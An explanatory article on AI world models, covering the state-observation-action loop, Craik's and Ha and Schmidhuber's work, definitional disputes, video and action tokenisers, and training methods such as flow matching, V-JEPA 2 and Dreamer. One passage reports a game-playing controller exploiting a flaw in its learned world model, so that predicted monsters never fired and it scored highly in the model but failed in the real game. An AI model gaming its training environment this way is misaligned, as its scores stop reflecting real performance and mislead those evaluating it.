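# World models as an alternative to language models: how they learn from physical space and what their training environments leave out

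## What a world model is

A world model is an AI system that has learned to predict how an environment will change, ideally in response to a particular action. It learns from video, 3D scans, sensor recordings and logs of what a machine did and what happened next. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns mainly from text, and its basic task is to predict the next token (one unit of a sequence, such as a piece of a word). Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Alibaba, Tencent and startups such as World Labs are developing world models for robotics, vehicles, games and industrial simulation. Advocates often present them as an alternative to language models, although many current systems combine the two.

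A robot can practise inside a world model before it acts in the real world. The Stanford policy brief by Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, warns that every system trained this way inherits the model's errors. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition of the term. People apply it to video generators that do not model actions, to climate simulators, and to whatever language models represent internally.

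### The loop of state, observation and action

Most technical definitions of a world model are based on a diagram from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup of coffee across a kitchen table to a guest. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next: where the cup is, how fast it is moving, how full it is, how slippery the table is. The robot can't access the state directly. It receives *observations*, in this case a camera image and force readings from its joints, which give only a partial view and may not reveal a film of water under the cup. An *action* is what the robot does, such as a 3-centimetre push at a certain speed. The push changes the state, the new state produces a new observation, and the loop repeats.

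*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. Its two main parts are the probability of the next state given the present state and the action, p(next state | state, action), and the probability of an observation given the state, p(observation | state). "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. The robot doesn't have access to the state, so it works from its *history*, the full sequence of observations and actions so far. If the cup slid farther than usual on the last push, the history includes evidence about the water that is missing from the latest image.

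A *policy* is the rule that picks the action, written π(action | history, task) in Zhu's notation. In current robots it is usually a neural network that takes in images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. A *rollout* is a sequence of predictions in which each step builds on the model's own previous output. For example, the model predicts the next image from the present image and a 3-centimetre push, then predicts the one after from that predicted image and a second push, all without the real cup moving. An error in the first predicted position carries over into the later ones. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" for a sequence that really happened and "rollout" for an imagined one, though older papers often use "rollout" for both.

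### Two predictions side by side

- A language model estimates p(next token | earlier tokens).
- An action-conditioned world model estimates p(next state or observation | history, action).

Both models give a probability for the next item given some context. The difference that matters for the robot is that a world model takes the action as a separate input. The robot can therefore hold the history fixed, swap one action for another, and compare the predicted results. For example, the model might predict that the cup stops beside the guest after a short push but ends up on the floor after a long one. To plan this way, Zhu explains, a robot predicts the outcomes of several candidate sequences of actions, picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal, carries out only the first action, then takes a new observation and plans again.

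A world model has to predict the next observation while uncertain about the current state, the effect of the action, and how much of the result the camera will record. Instead of predicting pixels, many systems work with a latent, a compressed numerical representation. For a cup on a wooden table, the latent can drop the wood grain and keep the cup's position. The model still computes the latent from observations, so compression can't recover something the sensors missed, such as water in the cup.

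Ordinary video has no action labels, so a model that learns from video alone estimates p(next observation | earlier observations). Zhu calls this action-unconditioned prediction and points out that it averages over whatever people did in the footage. If most clips of a hand near a cup show the hand lifting it, the model will predict a lift, and a robot using the model has no way to specify a push and get a prediction for it. This is association rather than intervention, a distinction Oh borrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association is seeing that one thing tends to follow another, while intervention is working out what would follow if one acted. Zhu still considers video prediction a useful start because later training on a smaller set of action-labelled recordings can build on it.

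Multiplying the probability that a policy picks an action by the probability that a world model assigns to the resulting observation gives the joint probability of the action and the observation. This joint probability can also be factored in the other order, by first predicting the future observation (the cup beside the guest) and then inferring which action would have led to it. Zhu uses this identity to explain world-action models, which are robot policies that build on a video or world model and learn to predict actions and future observations together.

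### From Craik's model to an agent trained in its own

The idea is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thought works by imitating outside processes. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level. It is a model because it works the same way as the tide in the respects that matter. Craik argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality "and of its own possible actions" in its head could try out alternatives and choose the best before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes Craik's sentence but leaves out the words about actions, which are closest to the modern formula. Craik also expected every such model to fail somewhere, because it differs from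 the thing it imitates.

Early AI researchers built world models by hand. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU used one to answer questions about toy blocks on a tabletop. According to Quanta Magazine, this approach did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on it, arguing that "the world is its own best model". In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a learned version, with one neural network to predict the world and another to choose actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits a 2018 paper with first making that design work at scale on raw images.

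In the first experiment in *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber used a simple car-racing game. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving and trained one network to compress each frame into 32 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next frame's 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and its own memory of what came before. A controller with only 867 adjustable parameters then learned to steer in the real game, using the compressed frame and the second network's memory. It averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Without the second network's memory, the controller averaged 632 and wobbled off sharp corners.

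In the second experiment, the task was to dodge fireballs for as long as possible in a version of the shooting game Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the predictive network to forecast the player's death as well as the next compressed frame, so it could replace the game during training. The controller practised only inside the network's predictions. In the actual game, it then survived about 1,100 time steps on average, against the 750 required.

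In early attempts, the controller learned to exploit a flaw in the model by moving so that the predicted monsters never fired, which did not work in the real game. The remedy was to add randomness to the model's predictions. With very little randomness, controllers survived an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100 in the model but 193 in the real game, fewer than a player pressing buttons at random (210). With more randomness, they averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, although individual runs varied a great deal. A high score in the model therefore did not show that a controller could play the real game, and at low-randomness settings it suggested that the controller was exploiting the model's flaws.

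### A model inside the agent, or an agent inside the model

The two experiments use the same kind of network in different roles. In the racing game, the world model is part of the agent, as Craik imagined, and helps it act in the real environment, whereas in the Doom task the world model replaces the environment. Google's more recent Project Genie turns a text prompt or picture into an interactive scene that an agent can enter. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* describes a hypothetical use in which Genie would generate a shop and a second AI, a robotic shopkeeper, would learn its job there.

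A robot that plans with an internal model gets a new camera image after every push, so wrong predictions soon become apparent. By contrast, a policy that trains in a generated world doesn't handle a real cup until training is over, so no real-world feedback corrects the mistakes it learns there.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also runs World Labs, offered another division in June 2026. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts systems by which part of the loop they output:

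- A *renderer* outputs observations, as pixels for people to look at. It can show the cup from any angle.
- A *simulator* outputs state: geometry, physics and dynamics that a person or a program can compute on. It can work out where the cup ends up after a push.
- A *planner* outputs actions, such as the movements of a hand that picks the cup up.

Li's scheme is useful for sorting products, but it stretches the term "world model". In the older vocabulary, a planner is a policy or contains one. Li's planners include vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on models first trained on images and text. Zhu criticizes such policies for not explicitly modeling how the environment responds to the robot's actions.

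Li also argues that simulation is the central one of the three, a view in which World Labs has a commercial interest. Its product Marble generates explorable 3D environments, and the June essay presents it as a first move into simulators. A month later, the Stanford brief by Zhang and colleagues, including Li, listed Marble as a renderer. The brief was also more tentative about how much depends on simulation, noting that some world-action models learn to plan directly from visual change.

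### Four hard cases

Disagreements about the definition are clearest in borderline cases. Zhu's definition is among the broadest and covers learned representations of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that support understanding, prediction or decisions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a model that predicts how the future changes under actions relevant to a robot. *OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) requires perception, action-conditioned simulation and long-term memory. The table applies these definitions and Li's to four systems. Where a source does not discuss a system, the entry follows from the wording of its definition.

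| Case | Zhu | Hou and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | World Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator that accepts no actions | Yes | No | No | Yes, a renderer |
| Hand-coded physics engine | No, not learned | Yes, by the wording | Supporting tool | Yes, a simulator |
| Navigable but static 3D scene | Yes, as structure | Only for moving through it | Supporting part | Yes, category unclear |
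| Language model improvising a text game | Yes, implicitly | Only if it helps a robot plan | No | No clear category |

The loudest argument is over whether video generators count as world models. When OpenAI released Sora, a text-to-video model it has since discontinued, many people called it a world simulator. The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made similar claims for the company's Veo model, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun disagreed. Zeng and colleagues exclude text-to-video systems because they neither observe an environment nor interact with one. Realistic footage is not enough to decide the question, since a generator can produce a convincing clip in which a glass shatters before anything hits it, an example from *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026). Hou and colleagues, however, count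 language instructions as actions, so a generator that starts from a robot's own camera image and takes the instruction "push the cup left" could qualify under their definition. The *World Models* survey would use two names, "predictive world models" for systems that forecast the results of actions and "generative world simulators" for those that produce realistic sensory data.

A physics engine is a program into which engineers have written the laws of motion. It fits the action-conditioned formula better than most learned systems do, because it computes the next state from the current state and a push. Craik would have had no reason to exclude it, since his own examples were hand-built machines. It is excluded only if a world model has to be learned. Li's essay mentions a physics engine among the things people call world models, but even it describes world models in general as learning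 the structure of space and time. The requirement matters because the two kinds of system have gaps for different reasons. The engine lacks the water under the cup if no engineer put it there, while a learned model may lack it because no recording captured it, which is harder to notice.

In the static 3D scene, a visitor can walk around the cup but cannot push it. The formula holds for movement, because walking is an action that changes the view, but it fails for contact. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) distinguishes world reconstruction, which fills in a scene from partial views, from world simulation, which predicts how the scene will change. The static scene offers only reconstruction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of how physical states change, and the static scene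 doesn't meet that definition because nothing in it changes state. Marble's output is a borderline case. Along with the visible scene, it includes collision meshes, which are surfaces that a physics engine can use to calculate contact. The layout therefore comes from a learned model, while the motion comes from hand-written code.

The text game fits both formulas. A player types "push the cup off the table" and the language model writes that it breaks. The typed command is an action, the reply is an observation, and the transcript so far is the history. The system therefore estimates p(next observation | history, action) by predicting one token after another. Zhu accepts language models as implicit world models on roughly these grounds, since text is full of actions and their consequences. Hou and colleagues allow states made of symbols instead of pixels, but they also require predictions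 that help a robot act, and a game set in an invented kitchen may not provide them. Zeng and colleagues rule out code generation and web search for lacking multimodal input and any understanding of the physical world, and the same objection applies to a text-only game. Whichever definition is used, only experiments can show how much a model can learn about real cups from text.

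## How physical space is turned into tokens

Before a world model makes predictions, a tokeniser usually converts the video into a much shorter sequence of numerical units, and the model works with that sequence. Language models also use a tokeniser, but their text already consists of letters and words that people chose. A camera pointed at the coffee cup produces tens of millions of colour values a second, with no marked boundary between cup, table and hand. A network has to learn to summarise these values, and it can't keep everything. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokBench* that the information lost at this stage limits the quality of anything a model generates.

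### From a clip to a grid of vectors

Suppose a clip shows the robot pushing the cup. The model first cuts the clip into blocks that extend through space and time, for example 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and 8 frames long. Each block contains 2,048 pixels, or 6,144 numbers, because every pixel has a red, green and blue value. The encoder, a neural network, turns each block into a short list of numbers called a vector. Its layers also mix in information from surrounding blocks, so the vector for the cup's handle can reflect where the rest of the cup is.

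A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original pixels from the vectors. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt clip as close to the original as possible. In its simplest form, the reconstruction loss is

L = ‖x − D(E(x))‖₁

where x is the clip, E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and the bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences, pixel by pixel. Nobody labels the cup or the table. The network that Ha and Schmidhuber used to reduce a racing-game frame to 32 numbers learned in much the same way.

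A continuous tokeniser stops there and passes the vectors to the world model. A discrete tokeniser adds a step. It has a codebook, a numbered list of reference vectors e₁, e₂, …, e_K, and it replaces each vector z with the nearest entry:

k* = argmin_k ‖z − e_k‖²

The tokeniser keeps only k*, the index of the codebook entry closest to z. Suppose z is (0.8, 0.3) and the codebook has three entries, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distances are 0.73, 0.13 and 1.13, so the tokeniser stores "2", and the decoder later works from (1, 0). If the 0.3 reflected a slight tilt of the cup, the token no longer records it. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) traces modern visual tokenisers back to VQ-VAE, a 2017 design that learns the codebook together with the encoder and decoder.

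Developers accept the rounding because a finite list of codes lets a video model train by predicting the next token, as a language model does. Continuous vectors suit diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps.

### The Cosmos tokenisers

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes the continuous and discrete tokenisers that NVIDIA built for its Cosmos world models. The encoder begins with a wavelet transform, a fixed mathematical operation that shrinks the input fourfold in width, height and time. Later layers compress it further. Each stage uses only current and earlier frames, which suits a robot because it has no later frames to use. The tokeniser gives the first frame its own layer of tokens, so it can also encode a still image.

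The discrete version uses finite scalar quantisation instead of a learned codebook. It describes each block with six numbers, then rounds three of them each to one of 8 levels and the other three each to one of 5. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 64,000 possible codes. The nearest-entry rule still applies, because rounding each number separately picks the closest point on the grid.

NVIDIA also adds other losses to the simple pixel loss. A perceptual loss compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the original and the reconstruction. Further terms penalise errors in apparent motion and blurred texture. NVIDIA measured reconstruction quality with peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a score in decibels on which a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. On a standard set of test videos, early Cosmos tokenisers that compressed 8 times in time and 16 times in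 each spatial direction scored 27.6 in the continuous version and 25.1 in the discrete one, which uses rounding and had roughly 1.8 times the squared error. A continuous version with milder compression, 4 × 8 × 8, scored 32.8.

NVIDIA trained networks on the discrete tokens from scratch. Their design was modelled on Llama 3, a language model, but they had no language ability. They were the same kind of network as a language model, with a different vocabulary of tokens. The heavy compression sometimes distorted the output, so NVIDIA added a diffusion model that converts the discrete tokens into the finer continuous ones before decoding. The diffusion model can add plausible detail, but it can't recover the original detail lost in compression.

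NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists Cosmos 3 as the current family. According to *Cosmos 3* (2026), the model generates video using the continuous tokeniser from another model, Wan2.2, which stays frozen while the rest of the model trains. The tokeniser compresses video by a factor of 4 in time and, after a merging step, 32 in each spatial direction. Only text is still output as discrete tokens. For understanding images, Cosmos 3 has a separate encoder previously trained to match pictures with language. The same view of the cup can therefore enter the model in two forms, one suited to describing it and the other to redrawing it.

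### One clip, counted

A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames. If each frame is 1280 × 720 pixels, compressing the clip 8 times in time and 16 times in each spatial direction gives a grid of 15 × 80 × 45 positions, or 54,000 tokens. With a codebook of 65,536 entries, each token fits in two bytes, so the clip takes up 108 kB, compared with about 332 MB for the raw pixels. That is a reduction of about 3,000 times, but it overstates the practical saving because ordinary video files are also far smaller than raw pixels. The real Cosmos tokeniser would encode 121 frames as 16 layers, or 57,600 tokens.

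A written description is much shorter. The captions NVIDIA generated for its training clips averaged 97 words, or roughly 130 text tokens. For the continuous version, the table assumes two bytes per number, with the 8 × 8 × 8 compression and 16 numbers per vector that Cosmos used for its diffusion models.

| Form of the clip | Units | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 110.6 million pixels | 332 MB |
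| Continuous latents | 216,000 vectors | 6.9 MB |
| Discrete tokens | 54,000 tokens | 108 kB |
| Average caption | 130 text tokens | 0.6 kB |

The caption can describe a robot pushing a cup towards a guest, but it won't usually give the cup's position in each frame, which the 54,000 tokens can largely preserve. However, none of those tokens stands for "cup", so a model trained on them has to learn which patterns belong to one object. Processing so many tokens also takes a lot of computation, which is a strong reason to compress further. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, compares every token with every other, and 54,000 tokens make almost three billion pairs.

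### Adding the third dimension

Nothing so far obliges the vectors to specify how far away the cup is. A small cup nearby and a large one farther off can fill the same pixels. Developers add geometry in several forms:

- A *camera pose* gives the camera's position and the direction it faces.
- A *depth map* gives a distance for every pixel.
- A *point cloud* is a set of points in 3D space, usually with colours.
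- *Gaussian splats* are soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Thousands or millions of them together look like a solid scene from any angle.
- A *collision mesh*, which Marble supplies for physics engines, is a surface of connected polygons.

A pose and a depth map are enough to give each pixel a place in the room. For a camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, a pixel that is u columns to the right of the image centre and v rows below it, at depth d, lies at

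(d·u/f, d·v/f, d)

relative to the camera. If the cup's handle appears 100 pixels to the right of centre at a depth of 2 metres, and f is 1,000, then it is 20 centimetres to the right of the camera's line of sight. The pose converts that point into room coordinates, and doing the same for every pixel in every image produces a point cloud.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that uses this geometry as an input. Atlas works on sequences of text, images, camera poses and depth maps, and treats video as a series of images. Every image and depth map comes with a camera pose, so the model's context is a set of views at known positions rather than a list of frames. For example, a user can place two unrelated photographs at different points in space and have Atlas generate a hallway between them.

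Like a language model, Atlas produces one element of the sequence at a time, based on the earlier ones. But it generates each new image or depth map as continuous data, by gradually removing noise, instead of choosing codes from a list. World Labs describes it as a latent diffusion model, so it still works on compressed images and can lose detail.

Atlas can turn its output into point clouds and Gaussian splats, including regions that no camera recorded. In one demonstration, it used a single photograph of a garden to reproduce the garden accurately, but invented the surrounding property. Adding photographs of a cottage and the main house made the whole scene accurate. Atlas represents observed and invented walls with the same kind of splat, which matters if a robot will practise in the scene. The robot would also pass through a table made only of splats, because contact requires something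 like a collision mesh.

World Labs measured the accuracy of the geometry on seven public datasets. The average error was 2.5% of the distance, compared with 2.9% for the best of five specialised models. On KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, the error was 6.0%, which would be almost 2 metres for a point 30 metres away.

Autonomous-driving researchers have tried building distance into the tokens. *DriveUniTok* (2026) presents a single latent from which decoders can rebuild both the camera image and the depth measured by LiDAR, a laser range sensor. Its depth accuracy is measured only at pixels where the laser returned a reading. The discrete tokens in *Unified Driving Tokens* (2026) can be used to reconstruct images and to estimate depth and camera motion. Adding this geometry initially made the reconstructed images worse, but using several codebooks at once restored most of the lost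 quality. The images probably got worse because the tokens could hold too little information, not because appearance and geometry conflicted.

### Turning robot movements into tokens

An action-conditioned model also needs the robot's movements in a form it can process. The simplest method is binning, which divides each joint's range of possible values into equal intervals, usually 256. At each time step, the token for a joint is the number of the interval its value falls in. For a joint that turns through 180 degrees, one interval covers about 0.7 degrees. The robot policies RT-2 and OpenVLA use this scheme (*ActionPiece*, 2026).

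Binning produces long, repetitive sequences. A two-armed robot folding a shirt sets 14 values 50 times a second, which makes 700 tokens per second. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with a toy task in which a small network had to predict a smooth curve through four given points. As the sampling increased from 25 steps to 800, neighbouring tokens became almost identical, and the network eventually just copied the first value.

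The FAST tokeniser compresses a robot's movement before turning it into tokens. It uses the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG images, to describe each joint's movement over one second as a sum of slow and fast waves. It then scales and rounds the strength of each wave, which turns most of the values into zeros, and merges common combinations into single tokens with byte-pair encoding, a standard method for text. This shrinks one second of shirt folding from 700 tokens to 53 at about the same accuracy. Policies trained on binned actions made no progress at folding shirts or clearing a table, but training with FAST was effective on both tasks. The rounding loses some detail in sudden jerks, which depend on the fast waves. A policy using FAST also needs about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, compared with 100 for a version that generates continuous actions by denoising.

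Reconstructing actions accurately from tokens does not guarantee a good policy. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) evaluates 22 action tokeniser configurations and compares training for reconstruction alone with a method that also balances how often the codes occur and disturbs the tokens during training. For one configuration, the additions raised the success rate on one simulated benchmark from 73% to 86% but lowered it on another from 73% to 63%. *NAC* (2026) describes a variant that failed to reproduce the gripper command. A linear formula recovered the actions from that variant's tokens more accurately than its decoder did, so at least some of the missing information had survived the encoding.

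Cosmos 3 keeps actions continuous. It represents a movement as the change in pose from one moment to the next,

ΔT_t = T_{t−1}⁻¹ T_t

where T is the position and orientation of a hand, a camera or a vehicle. Three numbers describe the shift and six the rotation. For a robot, another value gives how far the gripper is open. A linear layer, with separate weights for each type of machine, converts these numbers into a token, which allows robots, cars and recordings of human hands to share one model. NVIDIA's term is "pseudo-actions", because they come from where the arm went and not from the commands to its motors. If a heavy cup makes the arm lag, the token contains the shorter movement but not the extra effort.

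Ordinary video lacks action labels. *RepWAM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates a substitute by training a small network to compress the change between two successive latent frames into four numbers. A second network must rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and those four numbers. Four numbers are too few to hold a copy of the later frame, so the first network has to summarise what changed.

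### What the encoding loses

The text tokens for "push the cup 3 centimetres" decode into exactly the same characters, so any detail missing from the sentence was left out when somebody wrote it. With visual tokens, nobody chooses item by item what to keep. Training preserves whatever most reduces the overall reconstruction error, so small details can be lost because they contribute very little to it.

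The end of a cable on the kitchen floor might occupy 16 × 16 pixels, or 0.03% of a 1280 × 720 frame. Even if the decoder got all those pixels as wrong as possible, the average error across the frame would rise by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. Perceptual losses weight errors differently, but *InsightTok* (2026) attributes many tokenisers' garbled text and faces to the same kind of dilution. It detects text and faces in the training images and penalises errors there separately, which helps only with features a developer has thought of in advance.

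Wu and colleagues passed videos through tokenisers and checked whether text-recognition software could still read the words in them. They used only words that the software had read correctly in the originals. The table shows the percentage still readable when the shorter side of the video was 480 pixels, and includes simple resizing for comparison.

| Encoding | Compression | Small words | Medium words | Large words |
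|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | None | 64.4% | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Cosmos, continuous | 4 × 8 × 8 | 5.3% | 46.8% | 86.8% |
| Cosmos, discrete | 4 × 8 × 8 | 0.9% | 20.3% | 73.7% |
| Step-Video, continuous | 8 × 16 × 16 | 20.3% | 54.2% | 87.1% |
| Cosmos, continuous | 8 × 16 × 16 | 0.4% | 9.4% | 61.8% |
| Cosmos, discrete | 8 × 16 × 16 | 0.02% | 0.9% | 13.8% |

At the discrete 8 × 16 × 16 setting used in the worked example, small words almost disappear. Step-Video, a tokeniser from a different developer, kept far more of them at the same nominal compression, so design matters as well as the rate. *VTBench* (2025) also found continuous encoders ahead on fine image detail, but there are exceptions. In Wu and colleagues' tests on still images, UniTok, a discrete tokeniser with several codebooks, left 45% of words readable, against 37% for the continuous VA-VAE. VA-VAE still had the better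 PSNR, so a good average score can hide the loss of details someone needs. These tests don't cover cables and table edges, which are harder to score automatically than words and faces.

Brief events pose a similar problem. At 24 frames a second, a layer of tokens that covers eight frames spans a third of a second, longer than a cup takes to tip off an edge. *MTC-VAE* (2026) reports that clips with little motion tolerate stronger compression in time. In a test in *Latent-Compressed Variational Autoencoder for Video Diffusion Models* (2026), an existing tokeniser scored 36.1 decibels on clips full of fine texture but only 33.6 on clips with fast motion. Most tokenisers nevertheless apply one fixed compression rate to everything, so a blank wall gets as many tokens as a falling glass.

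The driving model in *GAIA-2* (2025) converts 24 frames of 448 × 960 pixels into a grid of 3 × 14 × 30 vectors, which hold 384 times fewer numbers than the pixels did. Each vector has 64 numbers and covers an area of 32 × 32 pixels over eight frames. Through a lens with a 90-degree field of view, an adult 30 metres away would be about 27 pixels tall. A single vector might then have to describe the pedestrian, the kerb and the road behind them, which the model may well manage, though with little room for detail.

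How much a lost detail matters depends on the task. Ha and Schmidhuber, in *World Models*, noticed that their encoder reproduced irrelevant brick patterns on the walls in Doom but missed road tiles that the driver needed in the racing game. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) uses Atari games to compare IRIS, a world model with discrete tokens, with DIAMOND, which generates frames directly by denoising. In IRIS's predictions for the game Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward and back. Only a few pixels changed, but they determine whether the player should approach or flee. Agents trained in DIAMOND averaged 3,699 points at Asterix, against 854 for IRIS. At Demon Attack, IRIS did better, with 2,034 points against 288 for DIAMOND. The two models differ in more than their encoding, so the scores can't show how much of the gap comes from the tokens.

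Discarding some detail can help. *Planning in 8 Tokens* (2026) compresses images so heavily that textures and shadows are lost and the decoder has to make up new ones. The encoding keeps the layout and object positions, and the robot arm's motion in the predicted videos matched its actions more consistently than with a fuller encoding. *TaskSense* (2026) selects the relevant parts of the image before encoding, on the grounds that encoding a whole cluttered scene wastes capacity when the object that matters is small.

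Wang and colleagues keep the reconstruction loss but also train the latents to resemble the features of an existing vision model. They argue that training a tokeniser on pixels alone, as in Wan2.2, devotes capacity to background texture rather than to object identity and contact. A robot using their tokens inserted a test tube into a rack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 for a system built on a pretrained video generator and 1 for a vision-language-action model. Ten attempts per system are too few to establish that the tokens made the difference, and the systems also differed in their training data and design.

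## How world models learn to predict

A tokeniser can turn a clip of the coffee cup into a grid of numbers, but a second network has to predict how those numbers change after a push. Developers train that network in four main ways. It can fill in the tokens of the next frame, remove noise from future frames, predict features of hidden parts of a video, or predict rewards along with the next state. In all four, the network learns from recordings, without anyone writing down a law of motion. The methods differ in what counts as an error, so each trains the network to get different parts of the scene right.

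### Filling in the next frame's tokens

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, applied the language-model method to recordings of two-dimensional platform games. Their tokeniser has a codebook of 1,024 entries, so the model outputs 1,024 probabilities for each position in the next frame. Training minimises the cross-entropy

L = −Σᵢ ln p(zᵢ | earlier frames, action)

where zᵢ is the code that really appears at position i. If the model gives the correct code a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6.

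A language model produces its tokens strictly in order. The first Genie produces frames in order but fills in the tokens within each frame over 25 rounds, many at a time, so "next-token prediction" accurately describes only how it moves from one frame to the next. To prepare the model to fill in tokens this way, Bruce and colleagues randomly hid between half and all of the input tokens during training.

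The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct code. It is the same whether the model confuses that code with one that draws the cup one pixel too far left or with one that draws bare wall. Every position also has the same weight, so small objects contribute little to the loss, as they do in a tokeniser's reconstruction loss.

### Removing noise from future frames

NVIDIA trains its recent models by flow matching, a simple form of diffusion. They include Cosmos-Predict2.5, the subject of *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), and *Cosmos 3*. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, give the basic recipe. Take the latent of a real future frame, x₁, and mix it with random noise, x₀:

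x_τ = (1 − τ)·x₀ + τ·x₁

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean frame). The network f sees the mixture and has to output the direction from the noise to the frame:

L = ‖f(x_τ, τ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

In a world model, f also receives the earlier frames and the action. Suppose one number in the latent gives the cup's position, its true next value is 3, and the noise is −1. At τ = 0.25 the mixture is 0, and the correct output is 4. To generate a frame, the model starts from noise and changes it in small steps in the direction it predicts. With four steps of size 0.25 and a prediction of 4 each time, the value goes from −1 to 0, 1, 2 and 3.

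Starting from noise helps when the future is uncertain. Suppose a cup near the edge is equally likely to stay at height 10 or fall to 0. A network trained to make a single prediction that minimizes squared error will predict the average, 5, which would put the cup in mid-air. A denoising model can predict either 10 or 0, depending on the noise it starts from.

Cosmos 3 denoises a stretch of video as a whole, so later frames can influence earlier ones. This method doesn't suit a player or robot that chooses each action after seeing the last frame. Hafner and colleagues therefore use diffusion forcing, which gives every frame its own noise level in training, so that the model can later denoise one new frame while past frames stay almost clean. They also train the network to take larger denoising steps, so that each frame needs fewer of them. Without this training, cutting the steps per frame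 from 64 to 4 raised the speed from 0.8 to 9.1 frames a second but worsened a standard video quality score from 306 to 875 (lower is better). With it, the score came back down to 329.

Flow matching sums squared errors across the whole latent. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a cosmetic mistake from a physical one, such as a cup on the wrong side of the table's edge.

### Predicting features of the hidden parts

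Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, present a model from Meta that never has to produce a picture. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. The training procedure hides parts of a video and asks for a description of them in the model's own features:

minimise ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

In this formula, y is the full clip and x is the same clip with patches removed. The encoder E turns the visible patches into vectors. The predictor P takes those vectors and markers Δ, which give the positions of the missing patches, and predicts the vectors for the missing patches. The targets come from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of E's.

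The copy is meant to prevent collapse, a failure in which the encoder gives every patch the same vector, making the predictions perfect but useless. The stop-gradient operation, sg, means that training adjusts only the prediction to make the two match, not the target.

Because the model doesn't have to rebuild pixels, its encoder can leave out details that can't be predicted from the surroundings, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. The resulting representation can still be larger than the image. For a 256 × 256 image, which has about 197,000 colour values, V-JEPA 2 produces 16 × 16 vectors of 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers. What the features omit depends on the training objective and can't be inferred from the representation's size. According to the survey *World Models*, an earlier JEPA also needed much less computation than methods that rebuild masked content.

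At this stage the model can fill gaps in videos but has not been trained on action data. Assran and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video. The predictor uses the robot's movements and the features of the frames so far to predict the features of the next frame.

### Predicting rewards as well as states

The Dreamer family starts from a task. An agent collects experience, learns a world model from it, and then practises inside the model, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) sets out the parts of the third version, DreamerV3:

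- a memory, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which the last state and action update
- an encoder, which reads a latent zₜ from the memory and the new image xₜ
- a dynamics predictor, which has to guess zₜ from the memory alone
- predictors for the reward rₜ and for whether the episode continues, cₜ
- a decoder, which rebuilds the image.

The loss at each step is

L = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + D

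where D measures how far the dynamics predictor's guess was from what the encoder found in the image. A small D means that the model can continue without images. The policy then practises on imagined sequences of latents, while a second network estimates the total future reward so that the policy can take account of events beyond the end of a short rollout.

The first Dreamer paper, *Dream to Control* (2019), considered dropping the image-reconstruction term and learning from rewards alone, which should be enough given a large and varied dataset. A model trained that way isn't pushed to represent a cable on the floor unless tripping over it lowers the reward. *MuDreamer* (2024) points out that with the image term, the hidden state has to carry all the information in the image, useful or not. *MuDreamer* and *Dreamer-CDP* both describe versions without the image term.

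Dreamer 4, the system in Hafner and colleagues' 2025 paper, replaces the older world model with a flow-matching transformer and introduces rewards later in training. The world model first learns from video and actions, then learns to predict rewards and to imitate the recorded players. After that, the policy trains on sequences the world model generates.

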